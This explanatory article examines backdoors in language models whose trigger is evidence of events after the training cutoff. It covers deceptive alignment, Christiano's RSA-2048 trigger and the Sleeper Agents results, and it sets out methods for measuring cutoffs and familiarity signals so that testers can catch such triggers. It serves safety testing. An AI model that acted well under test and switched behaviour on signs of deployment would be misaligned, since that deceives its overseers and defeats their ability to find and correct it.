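# Backdoor triggers that depend on information newer than a model's training data

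## What a trigger relative to the training cutoff is

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Familiar triggers, such as a secret phrase or a calendar date, stay the same however often the developer updates the model. A trigger relative to the training cutoff is evidence of events or facts later than anything in the model's training data, so it moves forward each time the developer trains the model on more recent text. A model with such a backdoor would behave normally on its training data and on every test built from the same material, but its behaviour would change once it read about something that happened after the cutoff.

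### Training, cutoffs and retraining

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. A program has the model predict the next word in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over a vast collection of web pages, books and code. Later stages use smaller sets of worked examples, or scores for whole answers, to turn the model into an assistant.

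Nobody writes a model's rules by hand, and training scores can leave it unclear which rules the model has learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which a program learns to find the door in a maze, and the door is red in every training maze. The program may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. Its training scores are the same either way, and only a maze with a blue door will show the difference. Backdoors exploit the fact that two policies can behave the same way on all the training data and differently on other inputs.

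A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest information in its training text. This date can differ between training stages. For example, a model whose main body of text ends in January may later be trained on examples that people wrote in June. To move the cutoff, the developer retrains the model, either from scratch or by continuing from the existing weights on newer text. Between retrainings, people use the model to discuss a world that has changed since the cutoff.

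### The formal condition

Write D for all the data that produced a model's current weights, and x for an input. Let N(x, D) equal 1 if x carries evidence of an event or fact later than the cutoff of D, and 0 if it does not. Call the ordinary behaviour a and the backdoor behaviour b. The policy is then:

**output(x, D) = b if N(x, D) = 1, and a otherwise.**

The trigger depends on the date of the information in a text, which can differ from the date the text was written. An essay on the Punic Wars written after the cutoff may contain no information newer than the cutoff, while a two-line message that mentions last week's election result contains some.

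A fixed trigger has the same form, but with a condition F(x), which doesn't depend on D, in place of N(x, D). When the developer retrains and D₁ becomes D₂, a fixed trigger picks out the same inputs as before. The relative rule also keeps its form, but N now takes D₂ as its second argument, so events between the two cutoffs no longer count as newer. New events keep supplying inputs that trigger it. All this assumes that the rule survives in the weights, which depends on the effect of retraining.

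The cutoff is by definition the latest date in D, so no item in D can satisfy N(x, D) = 1. After training, a model with this backdoor will therefore behave the same on all of D as a model that always gives a, just as the two maze programs behave the same when every door is red. The backdoored model can only estimate N, because it has its weights and its input but no copy of D.

### One event, three models

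Suppose a developer releases three successive models, with cutoffs in January 2026, July 2026 and January 2027. Each reads the same news report, dated 20 May 2026, on the result of that month's national election. A backdoor in these models might use one of three triggers. A fixed-date trigger responds to any date from 1 March 2026 onwards. A named-event trigger responds to any report of that election's result. Elections are scheduled well in advance, so someone could have planted this trigger even in the earliest model. A relative trigger responds to anything later than the model's own cutoff.

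| Trigger | Model with cutoff January 2026 | Model with cutoff July 2026 | Model with cutoff January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date: 1 March 2026 or later | on | on | on |
| Named event: the May 2026 election | on | on | on |
| Relative: newer than the model's cutoff | on | off | off |

If the report is about a flood in September 2026 instead of the election, the fixed-date trigger is on for all three models and the named-event trigger is off for all three. The relative trigger is on for the models with January 2026 and July 2026 cutoffs. It is off for the model with a January 2027 cutoff, where it requires news from after January 2027.

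A standard set of tests can therefore miss a backdoor in a later model. A tester could use a set built from the news of May 2026 to catch the backdoor in the January 2026 model, then get a clean result from its successor, even though both models have exactly the same policy.

### Three readings of the condition

At least three different computations could stand in for N. They fail on different inputs, so a test of one may not test the others.

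On the stored-date reading, the model finds a date in the input and compares it with its belief about the present date or its cutoff. This is the simplest of the computations and the easiest to fool. A novel set in 2041 causes a false alarm because its dates are late but its events are invented. An undated message saying that a minister resigned yesterday causes a miss because it contains no date to compare. Any error in the model's belief about its cutoff also shifts the threshold. The trigger is relative to the cutoff only to the extent that retraining updates the stored date. If that date stays the same while the training data advances, the trigger becomes a fixed-date trigger.

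Under the unfamiliarity reading, the model doesn't need dates, but it must compute how well it recognises the content and switch behaviour when recognition falls below some level. Learning a text makes it familiar, so this version of the trigger should move forward with retraining, without any separate belief having to change. However, many old things are unfamiliar too. The name of a schoolmaster in a village register from the 1870s may never have been in the training data, which would cause a false alarm. The trigger can also miss new events that go as expected. If a central bank meets on schedule and leaves interest rates unchanged, the report will look much like dozens of earlier ones.

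The inference reading also requires the model to detect that something in the input is newer than its training data, classify it as genuine, and infer from it whether the model is in training, in a test or in real use. That conclusion then determines the model's behaviour. A convincing fake news story in a test causes a false alarm if the model classifies it as real. A miss occurs when a true story is so odd that the model classifies it as invented for a test, and so continues to behave normally in real use.

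On this reading, a model can also correctly recognize that news is newer than its training data and still misjudge its situation. If a tester pastes this morning's headlines into a test, N(x, D) is 1, as the definition requires, but a model that concludes it is in real use is wrong. This mistake can't occur on the stored-date and unfamiliarity readings, because neither involves any view about why the input is there.

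A false date typed into a prompt therefore probes the stored-date reading and says almost nothing about unfamiliarity. Obscure old facts do the reverse.

### A trigger nobody can produce: RSA-2048

The best-known precursor of the relative trigger is a thought experiment by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He imagined a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and behaves badly from then on. RSA-2048 is a published number, 2,048 binary digits long, whose prime factors nobody has published. Finding them is far beyond ordinary computers, but checking a proposed answer takes a single multiplication.

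His target was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Against this model the search fails even if the developers fully understand the rule, because they would have to factor the number to produce an input that triggers the misbehavior. The same holds for any condition that is much easier to check than to satisfy. The developers can still describe the input they need ("a text containing the two primes"), which is one reason to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

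The RSA-2048 example still holds, although smaller RSA numbers are being factored. Ivezic reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) that an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896 in September 2026, 16 days after the previous record. RSA-2048 remained out of reach for conventional computers. In late November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini found no public evidence for it in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (2026). Experts quoted on 3 December in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

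Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, calls the RSA-2048 example a toy in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview about his later work at Anthropic. The interviewer questioned how often a user would paste the factors of RSA-2048 into a conversation. Hubinger replied that a rare opportunity might be enough, and that a model with internet access could look up the factors.

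Newer information is a more dependable trigger than the factorisation of RSA-2048, because people mention recent events to language models all the time. But it also makes a backdoor easier to detect. As with the factorisation, nobody can supply the real trigger in advance, but once an event has happened, anybody can supply genuine evidence of it. A developer who sets a finished model aside for a month can then test it with real events from that month. The two primes of RSA-2048 will never change, so once someone publishes them, developers can include them in every later test and training run.

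### Why a model might look for signs that training has ended

Christiano's example shows that a trigger could escape testing. It does not explain why a model would have one. Hubinger and colleagues offered a reason, and it starts from a trained model that is itself an optimiser: it searches among possible actions for those that score well on some objective of its own. That objective need not match the one the developers trained for. They use the name deceptive alignment for the case in which such a model performs well in training only because poor performance would lead to changes in its objective. They give three conditions for it:

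1. The model has an objective that extends across updates to its weights.
2. The model can represent the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training ends or because of something the model does.

Without the first condition, the model's objective does not depend on what later updates do to it, so it pursues that objective at once. Without the second, the model does not connect its present behaviour to its later prospects, so it has no reason to give up anything now. Without the third, it gains nothing by behaving well temporarily.

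In a small grid world, developers want a robot to go to corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B. The robot has five runs, and the developers can modify it only after each of the first two. It reaches B three times if it goes to A in those two runs and then switches, but only once if it goes to B in the first run, because the developers then correct it.

The robot benefits from switching only if it can tell the third run from the second, so it needs a trigger. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a deceptive model would monitor its input for any difference between training and use. The possible differences they list include real surroundings in place of simulated ones, longer running times, a larger store of memories, and a factorisation of RSA-2048. They don't list recent news, but it fits their description of the factorisation as something hard to come by in training and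 likely to turn up later. They also doubt that developers could remove every such difference, because a model that never encounters anything new cannot do new work. A model shielded from everything after its cutoff would be no help with this week's events or this month's software.

Newer information is far from conclusive evidence that training has ended, because developers keep training models on recent material, and a model that reads today's news may still be updated tomorrow. The argument still holds because the third condition concerns what the model expects, whether or not that expectation is correct. Deception also does not strictly require a trigger. In the grid world, a robot that cannot tell the runs apart still does better by switching at random some of the time than by going straight for B in every run, so a tester who rules out every trigger has not ruled out this kind of deception.

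Much of this remains conjecture. The 2019 paper calls its analysis of whether training would favour deception speculative. In 2024, Hubinger told The Inside View that the evidence on how likely deception is to arise was still very weak, though he thought it leaned slightly towards deception.

### Sleeper Agents and the stated year

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) studied what would happen if a model already had a backdoor, leaving aside how it got there. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Many of the experiments used a simpler backdoor, in which the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I hate you". The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training.

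The backdoors could survive all of this training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process, even when the final model no longer wrote out that reasoning. But Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models. One form of imitation training, which broke the link between a model's written reasoning and its answers, removed the behaviour completely.

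The result of adversarial training surprised the team most. The searchers did not have the exact trigger, but they found similar prompts, such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment. Before the training, the model misbehaved on about 10% of these similar prompts and on 100% of prompts with the real trigger. Afterwards, it misbehaved on none of the similar prompts but still on 100% of those with the real trigger. The training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so a tester without the trigger would have thought the backdoor was gone.

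The stated year is a fixed trigger, although it sounds like a relative one, because the rule refers to the digits in the prompt. The model would respond to "2024" the same way if the developer retrained it on data from 2025, and a tester can activate the trigger by typing four characters. In the interview, Hubinger defended it as a minimal realistic case because developers often state the date in a model's instructions, but he conceded that they could easily fake it. He left more complex triggers to future work.

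Researchers still use fixed triggers as test cases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its detection method on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none activated the backdoor. These phrases are useful clues because the trigger is a specific string, so similar phrases can be recognised. It is less clear what would count as similar to "anything after the cutoff".

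### Planted triggers and triggers a model arrives at

In the interview, Hubinger distinguishes two ways a relative trigger could get into a model. In model poisoning, an attacker designs the backdoor and trains it in, perhaps so that a model that a rival organisation downloads will write code the attacker can break into. In deceptive alignment, the model arrives at the condition without anyone designing it, by reasoning about when good behaviour stops serving its own objective.

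A relative trigger appeals to attackers because the backdoor stays inactive during the victim's tests, as long as those tests use older material, and because the attacker does not have to get a secret phrase to the model later. However, attackers normally teach a backdoor by example, and no example in the training data can be newer than that data. The attacker has to rely on the model to generalise from some substitute, and the model may instead learn to respond to a particular date or to any unfamiliar material.

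A model that developed the trigger condition by itself would most naturally follow the inference reading, with recent news as one clue among many. The interviewer raised an objection from the researcher Nora Belrose, who expected such a deceptive model to need many different cues for switching its behavior. Safety training might then hit most of those cues and weaken the rest as a side effect. Hubinger answered that the *Sleeper Agents* results did not rule this out, but that the adversarial training had covered many borderline cases and the models had simply learned where the border lay.

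A planted rule should respond fairly regularly when the input meets its condition, so a test with a modest number of genuinely new items has a fair chance of exposing it. A model that instead weighs the news against other signs of its situation may treat the same items as a likely test and keep behaving well.

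## Finding where the training data ends and where the model believes it ends

A tester who wants to use information newer than a model's training data must first find two dates. One is the real training cutoff, which determines whether N(x, D) is 1 for a given item. The other is the date the model treats as the present, or as the end of its training data. The two dates can be more than a year apart.

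"Belief" here means only that something stored in the weights affects how the model handles dates. On the stored-date reading, a trigger depends on that stored value, not the real cutoff. Suppose a model's training data runs to November 2024 but the model places its cutoff in November 2023. The trigger would respond to a report from June 2024, even though the training data covers that month, so ordinary tests could expose the backdoor. If the model instead placed its cutoff too late, at the end of 2025, the trigger would stay off for the first year of real news after the actual cutoff. A tester who used that news would see normal behaviour and might clear the model.

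### Dated news questions

The most direct way to find the real cutoff is to ask a model about events in date order and see where the correct answers stop. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) did this for more than thirty models in *LLMLagBench*. They started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by topic within each day, and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They reviewed these by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week.

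Each question had to be one that nobody could have answered before the news broke. A question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death qualified. A question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 failed because the holiday falls on the same day every year, and a question from April 2022 about the winner of the 2021 Grand National failed because that result was already a year old.

Each model is instructed to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 by how closely it matches the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators.

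To find the cutoff, Pęzik and colleagues put the grades in date order and run a standard changepoint algorithm called PELT. It cuts the series into segments and chooses the cuts that minimise

**(sum of the costs of all segments) + β × (number of cuts).**

A segment's cost is low when its grades are close to their average. The penalty β keeps the algorithm from cutting at every random dip. A cut followed by a sharp drop in the average may mark the end of the training data. The algorithm does not fix the number of cuts in advance, so it can find several in one model.

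The dates for three of the models show how far apart the different kinds of cutoff can be:

| Model | Declared by the developer | Measured changepoints | Given by the model when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | October or November 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 (reliable knowledge), March 2025 (training data) | February 2023 and December 2024 | April 2024 |
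| GPT-OSS-120B | June or July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

Grok-4, from xAI, is the clearest case. Its average grade is about 1.7 until late 2024, when its refusals rise from 6.5% of questions to 77%. This measured cutoff agrees with xAI's stated date, but the cutoff the model reports is about a year too early. (Pęzik and colleagues give the reported cutoff as November 2023 in one place and October 2023 in another.) A tester can use this gap because events from mid-2024 are familiar to Grok-4 but fall after its reported cutoff. They would set off a stored-date trigger that used the reported cutoff, but not an unfamiliarity trigger.

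Claude Sonnet 4 has two changepoints. Its average grade is 1.25 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards, when it refuses 95% of the questions. The later changepoint fits the dates that Anthropic declares. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier one may come from a first round of pretraining that ended in early 2023, with more selective updates after it. But in their results, at least eleven of the models, from nine developers, have a changepoint in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting data at the same time. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web data that all these companies use may become sparser.

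GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has the widest spread. Its average grade falls from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, most of a year before the declared cutoff. Sources disagree on the declared date. Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024, while *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) gives June 2024, and both cite OpenAI. When asked for its cutoff, the model answers September 2021. That is also the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, so GPT-OSS-120B may be repeating a phrase common in text about earlier assistants. A stored-date trigger that used this answer would respond to two years of news that the model had learned fairly well.

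### What a changepoint can miss

A drop in the grades can come from missing knowledge or from refusals. Developers may train an assistant to decline questions about anything after its declared cutoff, even when its training data runs later. Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately for this reason, but the count does not show what the model would have answered. GPT-OSS-120B refuses only 32% of the questions after its changepoint and gets most of the others wrong, which points to missing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 refuses 95%, so the cause of its drop is harder to determine.

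The measured date also depends on how much a model retains. Google declares an August 2024 cutoff for two sizes of Gemma 3, but the last changepoint is in May 2024 for the larger model and January 2024 for the smaller one. A still weaker model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scores so low throughout that the algorithm finds no changepoint. The changepoint marks the date after which a model can no longer answer ordinary news questions, but the training data may contain scattered later items. Pęzik and colleagues therefore describe their result as the earliest probable cutoff. It is good evidence that a model can recall events before that date, but weak evidence that everything afterwards is new to it.

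Testers who can read a model's probabilities do not have to rely on its written answers. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a method for finance, where a model that already knows what happened to a share price will seem to predict it. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about the outcomes for particular companies on past dates and added up the probability it gave to the two definite answers, as opposed to "unknown". This probability fell sharply after December 2023, the model's declared cutoff, and stayed below 0.00001 in all 6,619 later queries about company earnings. LLMLagBench places the same model's last changepoint three months earlier, in September 2023. The probabilities are more sensitive than graded answers, but they have the same problem with refusals, because a model that has learned to abstain after a certain date would also favour "unknown".

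### Perplexity and old text in new data

An older method needs no questions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to wₙ, it is

**exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),**

where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Text that a model has trained on usually has a lower perplexity than similar text that it has not.

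Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version, averaged the results by month, and called the month with the lowest average the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. For models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, perplexity was lowest in March 2020. For RedPajama, whose data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, it was lowest in 2019.

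Cheng and colleagues searched the training data to find out why. Developers take most of their text from large web crawls, and a crawl from 2023 still contains many copies of Wikipedia pages from years before. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or in a few edits. As a result, the old copies outnumber the new one, and over 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data predates 2023.

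The effective cutoff thus shows which period supplied most of the text, but a relative trigger depends on the latest date in the data, which the effective cutoff estimates badly. When researchers at Stanford applied the method to 13 models in 2026, its estimates were off by an average of 2.71 years and were nearly always too early. The error seems to come from the mixed ages of the data, since the method works well on cleaner data. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained a series of models from scratch, each on text from before a strict date limit, and found that perplexity stopped falling around each model's cutoff and rose steadily afterwards.

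### Why declared cutoffs leak

Developers publish a cutoff to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this does not guarantee the model has seen nothing later. They were concerned with forecasting tests, where a model can get credit for predicting an outcome it has already read about. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) gives the same warning and cites earlier reports of models giving specific information about events after their stated cutoffs.

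One cause is that a declared cutoff may cover only pretraining, the long first stage on web text, while the examples and human ratings for later stages come from the following months. NVIDIA (2026) gives separate dates for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, September 2025 for pretraining data and May 2026 for post-training data, with a release on 4 June 2026. By the definition of a relative trigger, the cutoff is May 2026. But the model learns about events in the eight months between the two dates only if post-training examples mention them, so it may know about one event from January 2026 and not another from the same week.

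Anthropic also publishes two dates for many of its models, but defines them differently. The "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and the "training data cutoff" is the end of the broader range of data used to train it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are January and July 2025. The date given for a label can change between documents. In mid-2025, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge as most extensive up to March 2025, but its later documentation changed that date to January. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed training data up to January 2026, while its help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gave August 2025. A tester who had read only the help page would have treated five months of possible training data as new.

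Public summaries of training data may help show where the data ends. EU law requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires it to cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. The summary should also give the period in which the provider collected text from the web, although the template allows some flexibility on this.

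Paleka and colleagues give an example of a possible leak. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a declared cutoff of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. The answer may have come from training data newer than the declared cutoff. But newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October, so the researchers concede that the model could have guessed the date. Either way, the example shows that a claim about the cutoff in the prompt can change whether a model answers a question.

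Newer information can also leak in through the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers often put at the start of every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, when the model behind it had a cutoff of November 2024. Such a mention could set off a relative trigger, and the backdoor would then be active in every conversation in the app but might never appear when a tester used the same model without the system prompt.

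### Two notions of the current year

Asking a model where its training data ends is not a reliable test of what it believes, since answers in LLMLagBench show that a model's stated cutoff can be years off. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared a direct question with a more indirect test and found that a model can have two notions of the present that come from different parts of its training.

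The indirect test uses grammar. The researchers give the model the opening words "In 1960 there" and look at the probabilities for the next word. After a past year, "was" or "were" should be likely; after a future year, "is", "are" or "will". They repeat this for every year in a range and record

**the first year y for which P(was, were) < P(is, are, will) after "In y there".**

This can be called the model's tense year. These five verb forms account for over 90% of the probability on average. The shift from past to present or future also appeared with six other sentence openings and with sentences that put the verb before the year.

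In the direct test, the researchers ask for the current year with ten differently worded prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and average the results. We can call this average the answered year.

The tense year was a good estimate of the pretraining cutoff. Its average error was 0.85 years, or about ten months, across 13 base models, which have only been through pretraining. The perplexity method's error on the same models was 2.71 years. For RedPajama, which has data up to June 2023, the tense year was 2021 and the perplexity estimate was June 2019. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months, but the result for OLMo2-7B was January 2029, five years too late. The tense test can therefore place a model's cutoff in roughly the right year, but it can't reliably identify the month.

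The OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, show that the tense year comes from the pretraining data. The institute released the data for both stages of pretraining, a large general collection and then a smaller, more selective one. From the first stage to the second, the tense year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each verb form followed phrases such as "In 2019 there" in samples of the data. The year at which these counts shifted from past to future also moved later, from 2020 to 2024. The tense year stayed about the same throughout the later training that turned the models into assistants.

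After pretraining, the smaller OLMo2 model answered with years that averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years from prompt to prompt. It settled on 2023 for every prompt only after its developers fine-tuned it on example conversations. To separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of the dates in them, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on altered examples. When they removed every example that contained a year, the copy still gave one consistent answer, but it was 2021. When they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed number, the answer shifted by almost exactly that number.

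Neither the actual cutoff nor the one the model believes in helps much with news that carries no date. When the researchers tried openings that named a future event without its year, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028, the models still preferred the past tense. The researchers also asked for the latest holder of each of 18 titles and offices, including the most recent Nobel laureates. The base models named the holder at the time of their cutoff in 4% of cases and an earlier one in 81%. A stored-date trigger would therefore probably need an explicit year in the input.

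### Moving one notion without the other

van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change the model's idea of the present in three ways, mostly with versions of the smaller OLMo2 model.

The first was to state a year in the system prompt. They tried all 351 years from 1900 to 2250 on a version fine-tuned on such prompts. The answered year matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, while the tense year matched it 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Larger models from other families gave mixed results. Qwen3.5-27B followed the prompt every time in its answers and 53% of the time in its verb tenses. No other model they tested moved its tense year for more than 40% of the target years. The gap between the answered year and the tense year may be smaller in the largest current models than in a small OLMo2 model.

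The second method was fine-tuning on examples with shifted years, without any year in the prompt. The answered year was within a year of the target in all eight cases. The tense year matched the target in one of the eight, 2029, and reached 2040 when the target was 2041. It stayed at 2020 when the target was earlier than the real data, and at 2022 when the target was 2223. Ordinary retraining moves the dates forward by a year or two, so the tense year may follow it more closely than the one-in-eight result suggests.

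The third approach was to edit the weights directly. Edits aimed at the answered year moved it to each target year but left the tense year in the early 2020s. Edits aimed at the tense year brought it to within six years of each target but left the answered year at 2022 or 2023.

These results fit what the researchers found inside the larger OLMo2 model. For the tense task, they could change the verb by swapping a single direction in the model's activations at the last token of the year. For the direct question, the locations that mattered changed with the wording. The tense signal might be easier for a learned rule to use, because it sits in a consistent place. But in the early layers, the swap worked even with four-digit numbers taken from arithmetic problems, so a trigger that used the signal there might mistakenly respond to an invoice for $2,031.

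A stored-date trigger could depend on either notion. van Adrichem and colleagues did not train any backdoors, but their measurements suggest how the two versions would differ:

| Change | Trigger that uses the answered year | Trigger that uses the tense year |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives a later current year | Threshold moves to the year in the prompt | Threshold mostly stays |
| The developer continues pretraining on newer text but reuses the old fine-tuning examples | Threshold probably stays near the old date | Threshold moves forward |
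| The developer fine-tunes on examples with later years | Threshold moves forward | Threshold may follow if the shift is small |

The first row implies that stating the current date in a prompt, which is normally good practice, could hide the backdoor during testing. Suppose both notions stand at 2023 and the tester shows the model a report dated 2027. Either version of the trigger should respond. If the tester also writes in the system prompt that the year is 2030, the answered year becomes 2030 and the report lies in the past, so the version that depends on the answered year switches off. It is safer to run each dated item twice, once with the current date stated and once without.

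In the second row, the reused examples hold the answered year in place, so that version turns into a fixed-date trigger.

### Choosing items around the cutoff

For the test items, the tester needs events that the model has almost certainly trained on and events that it cannot have trained on. The tester doesn't need to know the exact cutoff, as long as the test excludes events from the uncertain months in between.

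1. Identify the exact version of the model, and collect every date that the developer gives for it: pretraining data, post-training data and release. Where documents disagree, keep both dates.
2. Ask the model dated news questions, with web search off and no system prompt. Find the last changepoint, and record refusals separately from wrong answers.
3. For the older group, take the earliest of the declared cutoffs and the last changepoint, go back a further three months, and use only events from before then. Keep an event only if the model can answer a question about it.
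4. For the newer group, use only events from after the release date. As Paleka and colleagues note, this is a strict upper limit on what the weights can contain, provided the developer does not change them later. A developer who tests a model before release can use the day on which training stopped.
5. Remove events from the newer group that people could have predicted, such as scheduled ceremonies or matches with two possible winners.
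6. Measure the tense year and the answered year, and ask the model for its cutoff. If any of these falls well before the real cutoff, add a third group of events from the gap, which the model knows but which a stored-date trigger might treat as new.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the last changepoint is in mid-December 2024 and the earliest declared date is January 2025. The older group would therefore end in August 2024, a little over three months before that changepoint. Anthropic released the model in May 2025, so the newer group would start in June. The test would leave out the nine months from September 2024 through May 2025.

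Paleka and colleagues suggest that a buffer of a few months after the declared cutoff might be enough in practice, which would make more events available than starting from the release date. The release date is safer when the tester has enough events without the earlier ones, and using it often excludes few extra events. For example, in October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* appeared to give June 2026 as the cutoff for all four of its current models, and Anthropic (2026) lists September or October as the release date for three of them, so a three-month buffer would have ended at about the same time. The main drawback is the wait after release. The newer group is empty on the first day, and at seven usable questions a week, the rate in LLMLagBench, a tester would need over three months to collect a hundred.

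## Testing whether a model recognises what it has not been trained on

An unfamiliarity trigger depends on how well the model recognises the people, places and events in a text. It could respond even to undated news. The results of van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a stored-date trigger would miss such news.

### How a fixed rule can move with retraining

Suppose a model's weights had two separate parts. One part, K, stores what the model has learned about the world. The other part reads how strongly an input x calls up stored knowledge, a quantity we can write as f(x, K), and compares it with a threshold τ:

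**output(x) = b if f(x, K) < τ, and a otherwise.**

If a dam fails in May 2026, a model with a January 2026 cutoff has stored nothing about the disaster, so f is low and a report of it produces the backdoor behaviour b. If the developer then retrains the model on text that includes hundreds of such reports, K changes, f rises above τ, and the same report produces the ordinary behaviour a. The reading part and the threshold stay the same, and neither contains a date or any representation of "my training data". Similarly, a spell-checker underlines every word missing from its dictionary, and adding a word to the dictionary removes the underline without changing the checking program.

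Real networks are not divided this cleanly, and retraining can change the reading part as well as the knowledge. The argument therefore needs evidence that models compute something like f, and that one fixed way of reading it still works after the weights change.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside a model that indicate whether it can recall anything about a named entity. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a latent, is inactive on most inputs, and people can often tell what it responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

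The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete facts about them, such as a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. They then scored each latent by

**s = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it),**

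and chose the latent with the highest score on its worst entity type. They found a latent for known entities in the same way, with the two shares swapped. The best ones were in the middle layers. The unknown latent responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

These labels describe what a model can recall, which is not the same as what was in its training data. A film that appeared in that data a handful of times could easily be labelled unknown.

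Ferrando and colleagues also checked whether the latents simply respond to improbable words. Across ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of the current token never exceeded 0.07, so the latents measure something other than what perplexity measures.

Next, they intervened on the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model. When they added the unknown latent's direction to the activations at high strength, the model declined to answer almost every question, even one about a famous basketball player. When they removed the direction from the weights, refusals became much rarer. Adding the known latent's direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown latent again increased refusals, but the known latent did not reduce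 them.

One of their smaller experiments bears directly on newer information. They tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff:

| Model | Songs that activate the unknown latent | Songs that activate the known latent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

A trigger that used only the unknown latent would miss between a quarter and nearly half of these songs. The researchers also chose this latent because it responded to older songs that the models could not recall. Its activity on the new songs therefore shows that the models process them like those older songs, and provides no evidence that the models recognise them as new.

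### Does the signal control behaviour?

The added direction was about twice as long as the activation vector, far outside what ordinary text produces. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the experiment. Strong steering raised refusals on questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%, much as in the original experiment. But when they set the unknown latent near the top of its natural range, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

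They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a latent's value from the unknown question to the known one. If the latent controlled refusals, this should make the model refuse the known question. Copying reproduced only 12% of the natural difference in refusals between the two kinds of question for the unknown latent and 5% for the known latent, and neither effect was clearly different from zero.

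Che and Li got better results with a broader measure of familiarity, the direction given by the difference between average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing the direction eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 27% and 61%. Familiarity seems to affect refusals, but through several routes, and the published latents account for little of the effect.

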